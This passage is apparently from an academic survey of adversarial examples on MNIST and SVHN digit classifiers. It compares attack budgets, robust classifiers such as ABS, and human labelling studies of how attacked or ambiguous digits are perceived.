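Yang and colleagues conclude that the classes are well separated at the budgets they consider, 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN. MNIST is still separated at the customary 0.3, but SVHN is not separated at 16/255, which Qin and colleagues describe as typical, because both of its distances are smaller than 0.125.

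The SVHN figures already exclude three training images. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was noisy. Each figure in the table depends on a single pair of images, so it does not show how many SVHN digits have such close neighbours. For MNIST, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) lists 0.927 and 0.988 above the minimum of 0.737 for training images, which suggests the closest pair is unusual.

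Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated. For digits, this separation means that images of different digits are always at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier can choose the digit whose images come closest to the input.

1. Change an image of a 3 by at most $r$. The result is still within $r$ of an image of a 3.
2. Every image of another digit was at least $2r$ from the original, so it is at least $r$ from the result.
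3. No other digit is closer than 3, so the classifier can keep its answer.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows how to build such a classifier as a network with perfect certified accuracy on a separated data set, and gives $r = 0.369$ for MNIST.

The proof counts the original label as correct for every image within the budget. The 3 with a 5 superimposed at 0.3 is at a distance of 0.3 from the 3 and 0.7 from the 5, so the classifier in the proof labels it 3, as a rounding classifier would. Distances between existing images can't show whether people would agree. The smallest change that gives a different digit, $\varepsilon^*(x)$, is at most the distance to the nearest existing image of another digit, provided that people accept that image's label. But it may be far smaller, because an image can look like a 5 without matching any existing 5, and copying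 an existing 5 exactly usually means changing at least one pixel by almost the whole brightness range.

### What an l2 budget allows

Under the l2 norm, an attacker can completely switch a few pixels. Switching 25 MNIST pixels from black to white has an l2 size of $\sqrt{25} = 5$. Jacobsen and colleagues' l0 attack, which copies parts of another digit onto the source, changed a median of 25 pixels, so a typical image from that attack fits within an l2 budget of 5. The same budget would also allow the attacker to change 100 pixels by 0.5 each, or all 784 by about 0.18. Rounding pixel values does not defend against complete switches, because it leaves those pixels unchanged.

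An SVHN image has 3,072 values, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. An l2 budget of 5 lets an attacker shift all of them by 0.09, or 23 levels. If the attacker changes only a stroke of 100 pixels, each pixel in it can shift by 0.29, or 74 levels, in every channel. That is more than four times what a budget of 16/255 allows at any one pixel.

### Why some attacks draw a digit and others add noise

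A budget only sets the largest permitted change. The classifier determines which changes are useful, as a linear approximation shows. Let $w$ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the difference between the target's score and the source's score, $Z_t - Z_s$. A small perturbation $\delta$ then raises this difference by about $w \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations of l2 size $\rho$, the most effective is

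$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \text{which raises the difference by } \rho\,\|w\|_2.$$

The best perturbation is therefore a scaled copy of $w$. If $w$ looks like noise, so does the perturbation. If $w$ is positive along the target digit's strokes and negative along the source digit's, the perturbation draws the target and erases the source. If the classifier's gradients are large, $w$ is large and a small perturbation is enough to change the prediction.

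Ordinary networks have large, noisy gradients, so faint noise can change their answers. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied what such noise does inside an ordinary MNIST network. They attacked the network with untargeted PGD at a budget of 0.3, then trained an image generator for each layer to turn that layer's activity back into a picture of a digit.

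The pictures changed gradually from layer to layer. An attacked 0 became a 6 that reused most of the 0's outline, and an attacked 7 curved into a 3. When Zheng and colleagues fed the pictures back into the network, it gave the original label to 52.6% of those from the first layer but only 3.5% of those from the last. Although the attack had no target, 39.3% of the 0s ended up as 6s and 39.5% of the 7s as 3s. The noise thus had a similar effect inside the network to redrawing the digit. However, Zheng and colleagues trained their generators to produce realistic digits, so the pictures may look more like clean digits than the network's internal activity justifies.

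The noise itself also has some structure. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same image, which cancelled out the noise peculiar to each network. They found a masking effect, in which the perturbation is a negative of the source object and lowers its contrast, and a generation effect, in which it adds features of another class. The same two changes, fading and drawing, turn a 3 into a 5.

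Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations from 100 MNIST networks with the same design but different random starting values. The averaged perturbations for a 1 contained a blurred 4 under one attack and a clear 7 under another. On MNIST, unlike on photographs, even perturbations from a single network showed recognisable shapes. A separate network recognised the source digit from the averaged perturbation alone in 44% to 68% of cases, depending on the attack. People took a similar test only with photographs. Choosing among 20 classes, they identified the source object in 80.7% of averaged perturbations from one attack. These results do not show that people misread the attacked images, in which the original object is usually much stronger than the perturbation.

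Adversarial training should make these shapes easier to see. Menn and colleagues argue that it reduces the size of the gradient, and that it removes noise first because noise adds to the gradient without helping the classifier. Their example is a linear classifier and two pixels that always have the same value. On clean images only the sum of the two weights matters, so weights of 5 and −3 work as well as 1 and 1. But an attacker can change the pixels separately. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the attacker can raise the score by 0.8 when the weights are 5 and −3, but by only 0.2 when they are 1 and 1. Training against attacks therefore favours even weights, which across a whole image look more like strokes than speckle.

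### A classifier that redraws the digit

In 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues built a classifier that has to compare shapes. Their paper, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, calls the method analysis by synthesis (ABS). ABS has ten generative models, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short code $z$. To classify an image, every model searches for the code that reproduces it best. The search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one in 50 gradient steps. The score for class $c$ is

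$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Bigl(-K(z) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2\Bigr) + C,$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the picture that the model for digit $c$ draws from code $z$, $K(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes, and $\sigma$ and $C$ are constants. The highest score wins. In short, the classifier asks which digit model can draw the closest copy.

This formula determines what an efficient attack looks like. If $G_t$ and $G_s$ are the best copies by the target's and the source's models, the gradient of $\ell_t - \ell_s$ is

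$$w = \frac{G_t - G_s}{\sigma^2},$$

the target's copy minus the source's copy. By the argument above, the most effective small perturbation adds ink where only the target's copy has it and removes ink where only the source's copy has it. Schott and colleagues designed an attack for ABS along these lines. It repeatedly blends 1% of the most likely other digit's copy into the image until the answer changes.

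They compared ABS with other classifiers, including Mądry and colleagues' network, a plain convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran many attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. "Binary" versions round the pixels at 0.5 before classifying the image. The medians below are the perturbation sizes at which accuracy falls to 50%.

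| Classifier | Median l2 size | Median l-infinity size | Accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 | Median pixels changed (l0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 0% | 9 |
| Binary plain network | 0.9 | 0.34 | 64% | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 22% | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.34 | 88% | 4 |
| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 8% | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 0.44 | 77% | 36 |

ABS did best under the l2 norm, with a median adversarial perturbation of 2.3, against 1.4 for Mądry and colleagues' network and 1.1 for the plain one. Attacks can only overestimate the smallest perturbation that would work, so Schott and colleagues also derived a guaranteed minimum, which averaged 0.69 for ABS. A better attack might therefore succeed with perturbations well below 2.3.

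In the l-infinity columns, rounding raised accuracy at 0.3 from 0% to 64% for the plain network and from 8% to 77% for ABS, though Binary ABS also had slightly adjusted class scores. A ranking can also depend heavily on the budget. Mądry and colleagues' network beats Binary ABS by 88% to 77% at 0.3, but Binary ABS would be far ahead at 0.35, because Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a budget of exactly 0.3 and its accuracy falls steeply just beyond that.

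Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved only if a classifier reached 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples began to look as if they could belong to either class. They report that ABS came close, with adversarial examples near the perceptual boundary between the original digit and the wrong one. The perturbations that fooled the plain network were almost imperceptible. Those that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network were clearly visible, but the resulting images made little sense as digits.

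These judgements come from inspecting printed examples, including one randomly chosen image per digit, not from a group of people's labels. If they are right, the usual score is unfair to ABS, because it counts an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a failure when the classifier labels it a 9, even though people might also be split. Qin and colleagues' capsule networks, covered in a later section, raise the same issue on SVHN.

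ABS itself did not scale well. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### A dispute over the nearest neighbour

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion by attacking a much simpler, nearest-neighbour classifier. They moved each MNIST image away from its nearest neighbours of the same digit and towards those of other digits. The resulting images began to look like the target digit, unlike those from a standard gradient attack on Mądry and colleagues' network. They thought most people would recognise one attacked 0 as an 8, yet Mądry and colleagues' network still classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. They suggest that this is as much an error as misclassifying an image from a standard attack. This evidence is again visual, and the published comparison has only four original digits.

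They also report that the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 0%. But the attack had targeted the network, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was tested on the same images, which makes the comparison less impressive. When Schott and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier directly, its accuracy was 22% at a budget of only 0.3.

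Schott and colleagues say that Mądry and colleagues' network "overfits" the l-infinity norm, because it resists l-infinity attacks but not l0 or l2 attacks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did exactly what it was trained to do. They prove that for two classes arranged as concentric spheres, no single boundary is best under both the l-infinity and l2 norms, and that the gap in l2 robustness between the two best boundaries grows with the number of dimensions. They add that ABS has the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.5 but 8% at an l-infinity budget of 0.3.

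### The shadow of the target

The change of digit is most obvious in targeted l2 PGD at a large budget, which neither study used. Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective*, ran this attack as the starting point for their own method, which aims to keep the digit's meaning. They attacked two adversarially trained classifiers, one for MNIST and one for SVHN, using one image of each digit and all nine wrong targets. They had to raise the l2 budget to 5 for most of the attacks to succeed. At that budget, the images that fooled the classifiers consistently lost their original meaning. Zhang and Wischik describe a "shadow" of the target digit in the attacked images.

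To explain the shadow, they treat the attack as a way of drawing random samples. They add random noise to each gradient step, a method called Langevin Monte Carlo, so that the search produces a range of good solutions instead of one. The probability of ending at an image $x'$ is then approximately proportional to a product:

$$p(x') \ \propto\ e^{-c_2 L(\theta, x', t)} \times e^{-c_1 D(x, x')}.$$

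The first factor is large when the classifier readily assigns $x'$ the target label $t$, since the loss $L$ is then small. The second is large when $x'$ is close to the original $x$ under the distance $D$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between them.

Zhang and Wischik then sampled from the first factor alone, without an original image. An ordinary classifier produced indistinct shapes that only roughly resembled digits, while an adversarially trained one produced clearly recognisable digits. On this account, an attack on a robust classifier produces a compromise between the original digit and the classifier's picture of the target, and the shadow is the part of the target that remains visible.

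The explanation fits the gradient argument, but earlier MNIST results complicate it. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and changed it until Mądry and colleagues' network gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%, but the resulting images were unrecognisable. The two studies used different search methods and separately trained copies of the network. Zhang and Wischik trained theirs against 10 PGD steps, while the original work used 40. Either difference might explain the disagreement, and both studies rely on how a few images looked.

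An attacker also may not need an l2 budget of 5. On Mądry and colleagues' network, Schott and colleagues found a median perturbation of 4.8 with an iterative gradient attack, but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The network's thresholds are a likely cause. The gradient is zero for a pixel below the threshold, so it doesn't show that brightening the pixel further would help. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports similar threshold filters in another MNIST network, but finds no consistent link between their number and how badly gradient attacks fail.

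Zhang and Wischik trained their MNIST classifier under the l-infinity norm with a budget of 0.3, as Mądry and colleagues had, so it may have had the same weaknesses. Their attack was targeted, which usually requires a larger change than causing just any wrong answer, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, smaller perturbations that leave the digit readable may well exist for some of the images that PGD turned into another digit. The results show what this attack does to such a classifier, but they don't show that every successful attack must change the digit.

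The choice of loss also affects how much of the target appears. Zhang and Wischik attacked 36 MNIST test images with 1 as the target, once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, and once with Carlini and Wagner's penalty. On the images that were not already 1s, the classifier gave the target a probability of 71% to 85% with cross-entropy and 16% to 44% with the penalty. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the image comes to resemble the target more strongly, even after the classifier has changed its answer, but the penalty does not. With the penalty, the original digits mostly turned grey, as source strokes do in the pixel arithmetic. If a classifier's boundary between two digits lies close to the one people use, an attack that stops at the boundary will tend to leave an ambiguous digit, while one that uses its whole perturbation budget will tend to leave a clear example of the target.

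## What do people see in attacked MNIST digits?

Most judgements about how attacked digits look have come from researchers inspecting a few printed examples. Larger groups of people have also labelled altered and artificial digits, and their answers depended heavily on the question. People mostly named the original digit when asked which digit an attacked image showed. When researchers ruled out that answer, people picked the attacker's target slightly more often than chance.

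These experiments used images made by attacking an ordinary network without adversarial training. Later studies used computer-generated digits, unaltered MNIST digits, or both. None of them showed people the images from l2 attacks on robust classifiers in which Zhang and Wischik saw a shadow of the target. The closest work is by Tramèr and colleagues, who had 40 people label altered digits. A later section gives their results.

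### One answer per image

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, measured how much an attack could change before people stopped recognising the original digit. Their attack tries to alter as few pixels as possible. At each step it looks for two pixels, $p$ and $q$, that would raise the target's score and lower the other digits' total score if both became brighter:

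$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} > 0, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} < 0,$$

where $F_j$ is the network's score for digit $j$ and $t$ is the target. The attack picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, turns both pixels fully white and repeats. It stops when the network gives the target answer or when 14.5% of the pixels have changed. Against LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits, it reached the target in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

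Papernot and colleagues then recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Called a digit | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Below 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| Above 14.29% of pixels changed | not stated | 71% |

The unaltered row comes from a test with 74 people and 222 images. The other two rows come from another test, with 184 people and 1,707 altered images. The threshold of 14.29% is 112 pixels, far more than the attack usually needed, so most of its successful images fall in the middle row.

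In that row, people still gave the original label nine times out of ten, but their error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%. Papernot and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong answers matched the target. If both percentages are shares of all images, about 5% of answers were "not a digit" and another 5% named a different digit, so at most 5% could have matched the target.

They conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", which goes further than their data. They never asked whether participants noticed the added pixels, and white dots on a black background are easy to see. The answers show that people could usually read the digit despite the dots.

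A further test, with 203 people and 5,355 images, varied how much the attack brightened or darkened each chosen pixel. People were about as accurate as on unaltered digits when pixels changed by up to 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. When pixels changed by the full range, accuracy fell to 90% for brightening and 90.5% for darkening. But the darkening attack was much weaker against the network and reached its target in only 64.7% of attempts.

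This attack changed more pixels on average than the 20 that turned Tramèr and colleagues' 3 into a 5, yet it usually left the digit readable. Those 20 pixels formed and removed strokes, while this attack changed the pixels to which an ordinary network's scores were most sensitive. The brightening version cannot erase any of the source digit's ink. It can close a loop but cannot reduce an 8 to a single stroke, which may be why 0, 8 and 9 were among the easiest targets to reach and 1 and 7 were the hardest.

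The usual score correctly counts most of these images as failures, because people read the source digit and the network predicts the target.

### A second choice

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, disputed the claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation. They took 100 of the attacked digits from Papernot and colleagues' paper and showed them to 200 people on Mechanical Turk. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess which digit the machine had seen. Participants chose from a row of clean digits, but could not choose the image's original digit. With nine options, random guessing would match the network 11.1% of the time.

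Zhou and Firestone describe this as asking which digit people would have picked if they could not give their first impression. But participants were predicting a machine's answer, which is a different task. The difference may be small, because in a separate experiment with pictures of objects, people agreed with the network about equally often whether they guessed its answer or labelled the picture themselves.

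After excluding people who did not finish or who clicked too fast, Zhou and Firestone had 164 participants. Of these, 89% matched the network more often than chance. For 73% of the images, participants chose the network's answer more often than chance.

The 89% is the share of participants who matched the network on at least 12 of 100 images, not the average rate of agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that average from the same data and got 16%. Guessing would have given about 11%.

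The two figures are consistent. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching the network on each image, about 89% of them would reach 12 matches, so a weak tendency that nearly everyone shares can produce a very high percentage on this measure. Guessing can also produce a high percentage. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network in one of the object experiments. The equivalent figure for the digits is a little over 40%.

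People chose the target more often than chance in only 73% of the images. If the target were equally visible in every image, an average agreement of 16% among 164 people should have put about 95% of the images above chance, so the traces of the target must be clearer in some images than in others. In about a quarter of the images, people chose the target no more often than they would have by guessing at random.

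The small excess of agreement over chance probably comes from the added pixels rather than from ordinary similarities between digits. A person might answer "9" for every attacked 4 because the two digits look alike, but that would not help much if the 100 images covered all pairs of source and target about equally, as Papernot and colleagues' published grids do. Each 4 in such a grid has a different target, so always answering "9" would match the network on one 4 in nine, which is chance.

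The findings of Papernot and colleagues and of Zhou and Firestone can both be true because excluding the source changes what the percentages measure. Let $P(s)$ be the share of people who would name the source digit in a free choice, and $P(t)$ the share who would name the target. If removing the source from the options simply rescales the remaining answers, the target's share becomes

$$P(t \mid \text{not } s) = \frac{P(t)}{1 - P(s)}.$$

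Suppose that 90% of people name the source, 1.6% name the target, and the other eight digits share the remaining 8.4%. If the source is excluded, the target's share rises to 1.6/10, or 16%. An image can therefore produce the second-choice result even if fewer than 2% of people would read it as the target when free to choose any digit. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody asked the same people both questions.

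Zhou and Firestone suggest distinguishing what an image looks like from what people think it is. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An attacked 4 may likewise look a little like a 7 and still plainly be a 4. A classifier that can only answer with one of ten labels cannot express that difference, and neither can a person who has to pick one of nine digits. A robustness score should depend on which digit the image shows, so a classifier that answers with the target should be marked wrong even if people pick the target as their second choice.

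What people report seeing also depends on the answers they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with meaningless patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects. They gave people four labels for each pattern, including the network's. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three shared some visible feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The digit experiment avoided hand-picked alternatives by offering every digit except the source, but people could not answer that they saw no second digit.

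### A separate rating for every digit

Both experiments so far let people choose only one digit per image. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) let people rate all ten digits for each image. To find out which of nine MNIST classifiers best matches human judgments of digits, they built images on which the classifiers disagree. Ordinary test images are little use for this, because good classifiers give nearly the same answers on them.

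To make such an image, they took two classifiers, A and B, and two digits, $a$ and $b$, and started from random noise. They then adjusted the pixels to increase the score

$$c(x) = \min\bigl\{p_A(a \mid x),\ 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\ p_B(b \mid x),\ 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\bigr\},$$

where $p_A(a \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier A gives to digit $a$ being present in image $x$. The score is high only if A is confident that the image contains $a$ and not $b$, while B is confident of the reverse. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. The method needs no true label and no perturbation budget, because at least one of the two classifiers must be wrong whatever people see.

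Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST test images. For each image, participants used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate the probability that each digit was present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could report two digits in one image or none. They also changed the classifiers' outputs to allow several digits or none, and scored each classifier by the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

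ABS, the classifier from Schott and colleagues that redraws the digit, predicted people best. Next came these three:

- a Gaussian kernel density estimator, which judges an image by its pixel-by-pixel closeness to stored examples of each digit;
- a capsule network that chooses the digit whose reconstruction best matches the image;
- a network adversarially trained under the l2 norm.

The other five did significantly worse. They included a network adversarially trained under the l-infinity norm, a kind that is very robust at the usual MNIST budget. Resistance to small changes at every pixel evidently did not make that network classify digits as people do. Golan and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a classifier can be robust at a large budget and still give answers that no person would.

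The images differed in a way that matches the gradient argument in the previous section. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, even if one classifier had been trained with examples of non-digits. Images involving the l2-trained network showed traces of recognisable digits. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with ABS, the density estimator or the capsule reconstruction, the image was almost always a readable digit, and it matched the image-modelling classifier's prediction.

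Schott and colleagues claimed, based on a few printed examples, that images that change ABS's answer look like the new digit. Golan and colleagues' results give this claim better support, but the support is indirect because their main images began as noise and had no source digit for people to keep seeing. They did report that ABS kept its advantage when they started from MNIST test images instead.

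ABS is still a poor model of how people read digits. On the 100 ordinary test digits, ABS and the density estimator predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary classifiers did. On the full set, each of the nine classifiers predicted a participant's ratings less well than the average of the other participants did. So a researcher cannot replace human labellers with ABS and expect the same answers.

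Dujmović and colleagues found similar results with images that other researchers had evolved from scratch to fool MNIST networks. People chose among the ten digits, so guessing would match the network's label 10% of the time. They did no better than that on noise-like images and only slightly better on images with regular patterns. So not every image that a network labels confidently contains the small traces that Zhou and Firestone found in attacked digits.

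### Digits generated to be ambiguous

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, set out to generate digits that people disagree about. Their data set, variMNIST, shows how well a classifier's uncertainty predicts human disagreement. Its share of ambiguous digits does not measure how often an attack makes a digit ambiguous, because the digits were generated without a source image or a perturbation budget.

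The images come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images by removing it step by step. At each step, Wei and colleagues also pushed the image towards a boundary between two digits, in one of two ways. Uncertainty guidance makes a single classifier give both digits about the same probability. Controversial guidance makes one classifier confident of the first digit and another confident of the second. The diffusion model keeps the images close to handwriting. Without it, images generated at a classifier's boundary tended to be so noisy that people labelled them almost at random.

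In a preliminary experiment, people answered "Is this image a digit?" for about 20,000 images. A network trained on those answers then steered image generation and screened out images that did not look like digits, rejecting any with a score below 0.5. The remaining images are therefore more often ambiguous between digits than illegible.

For the main experiment, Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people, showed each of them 500 images, and asked them to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each image, with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who scored below 70% on a few easy control images. That failure rate is very high for a task on which Papernot and colleagues' participants scored 95.3%, so an online study may have to remove many careless participants. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, or about six per image.

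With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares of people who chose the two intended digits, Wei and colleagues sorted the images as follows.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Success | $p_1 + p_2 \ge 80\%$ and the smaller share is at least 10% |
| Bias | $p_1 + p_2 \ge 80\%$ and the smaller share is below 10% |
| Failure | $p_1 + p_2 < 80\%$ |

Success and bias together made up nearly 80% of the images, so people usually saw one or both of the intended digits. But success is easy to reach with only six answers per image, because a single answer is 17% of the total and the requirement is 10%. An image that five people read as a 4 and one person reads as a 9 therefore counts as a success, even if the 9 was a misclick.

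About half the images produced little or no disagreement, even though all of them came from a classifier's boundary. The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Some pairs apparently have no readable forms in between, so an attack that moves an image from an 8 to a 1 may be more likely to pass through shapes that people cannot read as either digit, though nobody has tested that on these images.

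Wei and colleagues measured disagreement about each image by its entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=0}^{9} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of people who chose digit $c$. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as answers spread over more digits. People also took longer over images with higher entropy (a rank correlation of 0.55), which suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real difficulty.

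The researchers then calculated the entropy of the classifiers' probabilities. For a small VGG convolutional network with ordinary training, the rank correlation between its entropy and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08. After further training on a mixture of MNIST and people's answers to variMNIST, the correlation rose to 0.74. The low starting value is partly due to how the researchers made the images. Many had to leave a classifier either evenly split or very confident, which limits how far its entropy can vary. Still, an ordinary network's uncertainty is clearly a poor measure of human disagreement on such digits, and a network can learn to predict that disagreement from fairly few answers per image.

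When two classifiers disagreed about an image, people chose the digit predicted by VGG or CORnet, both convolutional networks, nearly 60% of the time, and the digit predicted by a simple logistic regression only about 20% of the time. Golan and colleagues found that VGG predicted people's judgments poorly, but the results differ because the images did. Golan and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels without restriction, while Wei and colleagues kept every image close to real handwriting, where ordinary networks match people's judgments much better.

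Some of the disagreement comes from differences between individuals. Wei and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network on each participant's answers, and for 241 of the 246 participants, the copy predicted those answers better than the shared network did. They also generated images for pairs of people in a laboratory, meant to make one person see the first digit and the other see the second. Among the images on which the two people split between the intended digits, the share that split in the predicted direction rose by about 12 percentage points. The direction would not be predictable if all the disagreement came from carelessness.

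### Yes, no or unsure

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people about each of the ten digits separately for every image, as Golan and colleagues had, but people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" instead of using a probability scale. A person who answered "no" to all ten labelled the image as no digit.

People are bad at stating their uncertainty as a number, and when told to tick every digit that applies, they tend to tick the first plausible answer and give little thought to the rest. Participants were therefore asked a separate question about each digit, to make them consider every one.

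Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people about 3,045 ordinary MNIST digits and 2,484 digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, an artificial data set, and collected about six sets of answers per image. The makers of Ambiguous-MNIST blended an image generator's internal codes for two digits and took the labels from an MNIST classifier's probabilities.

They combine the answers into a soft label by counting a "yes" as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5, scaling each person's weights to add up to 1, and averaging over people. If one person answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, that person's label is two-thirds 4 and one-third 9. If five others answer "yes" to 4 alone, the image's soft label is 94% 4 and 6% 9.

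| | MNIST subset | Ambiguous-MNIST subset |
|---|---|---|
| Images with any variation between people | 39.63% | 80.52% |
| Images whose majority label differs from the original | about 3% | about 33% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.973 | 0.835 |

Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately included many hard images, so the 40% in the first row is not an estimate of how much of MNIST is ambiguous. They identified these images by tracking how a small network's confidence in each image changed during training. Tramèr and colleagues did not select for hard images when they found unanimity on 98 of 100 clean digits.

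The question's format also raises the 40% figure. In the example above, all six people think the digit is a 4, but the image counts as showing variation because one of them has a doubt about 9. Pavlovic and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Using only the answers in which a person had marked exactly one digit, they obtained 0.973 on MNIST, which is close to perfect. For the hardest images, the true level of disagreement lies somewhere between what the two measures suggest, because the calculation of alpha leaves out the people who saw more than one possibility.

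For about 3% of the images in the MNIST subset, people chose another answer more often than the original label. Most of these labels are probably not clerical errors. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a digit somebody wrote as a 7 is a 7 by intention, even if most readers take it for a 1. The two possible sources of truth discussed earlier, the image's history and people's reading of it, can therefore conflict before any attack.

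On Ambiguous-MNIST, people's majority answer differed from the classifier-made label for a third of the images. On images where people's answers varied, a LeNet trained on the classifier-made labels scored 88% against such labels but 56% against people's majority answers. Its confidence had almost no relation to how unsure people were (a rank correlation of −0.08). When the same kind of network was trained on people's soft labels, the correlation was −0.67, so it tended to be less confident where people were less sure. This agrees with the rise from 0.08 to 0.74 in variMNIST. A classifier's probabilities are weak evidence that a digit is ambiguous to people, unless the classifier has learned from people's answers.

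### How the question changes the amount of ambiguity

A robustness study that counts ambiguous digits has to use one of these formats, and the choice affects which images it counts. If people answer attentively, the formats should give roughly the results below for three images: a clear 4 with a hint of a 9, a 3 and a 5 superimposed at equal brightness, and an illegible smudge.

| Question | Clear 4 with a hint of a 9 | Superimposed 3 and 5 | Smudge |
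|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit, from 0 to 9? | nearly all answer 4 | split between 3 and 5 | scattered answers |
| Is it a digit, and which? | nearly all answer 4 | split between 3 and 5 | mostly "not a digit" |
| Which digit, apart from the source? | mostly 9 | mostly the digit that is not the source | scattered answers |
| How probable is each digit? | 4 high, 9 low | 3 and 5 both high | all low |
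| Yes, no or unsure for each digit? | yes to 4, some unsure about 9 | yes to both | no to all |

Asking people for their second choice makes the clear 4 look almost as strongly tied to the attacker's target as the superimposed image. This question is sensitive to faint traces of the target, but it cannot distinguish a readable source digit from a real tie between two digits. Asking for a single forced choice separates those two images well, but it works poorly for the smudge, because people have to name digits they don't really see and so appear to disagree. Offering "not a digit" as an answer, as Papernot and colleagues did, removes most of that problem.

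If each person can choose only one digit, a tied vote also doesn't show what people saw. Suppose half answer 3 and half answer 5. Each person may see both digits clearly, see one and miss the other, or be guessing from a few faint strokes. Rating each digit separately can distinguish these cases. This matters for attacked MNIST digits because an l-infinity attack with a budget near 0.5 can leave two equally bright digits, while an attack that breaks up strokes can leave none.

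In every format, the number of answers per image limits what the results can show. Papernot and colleagues' participants misread 4.7% of unaltered digits. If such errors were independent and equally likely on every image, about a quarter of unaltered digits would get at least one wrong answer from six people. One dissenting answer out of six is therefore weak evidence that a digit is ambiguous.

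## What do people see in attacked SVHN house numbers?

People who labelled attacked MNIST digits usually still saw the original digit. The main evidence on SVHN is a 2020 labelling study by Qin and colleagues, which found nearly the opposite. Of the black-box attack images that fooled their classifier and escaped its detectors, people read about 70% as the attacker's target digit. The classifier was designed to have this effect. For attacks on an ordinary network, the figure was about 14%.

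### Zeros in a compression attack

The change of digit had already turned up by accident in 2017, when Kos, Fischer and Song attacked networks that compress images (*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*). In such a network, an encoder reduces a picture to a short code, and a decoder redraws the picture from the code. The attacker wants the recipient to see a different picture from the one the sender chose.

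Their best attack on SVHN looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \|E(x')-E(x_t)\|_2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $x$ the original image and $x_t$ a picture of the target digit. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, the second makes its code resemble the target's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. There is no fixed budget. The average perturbation had an l2 size of 2.80, which is what an attacker would get by shifting every colour value by 13 of the 255 levels.

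Kos and colleagues showed the results of attacking the first 12 test images that were not zeros, with zero as the target. The attack worked on 11 of the 12, which the decoder redrew as zeros. But two of the altered images themselves looked like zeros, and two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas.

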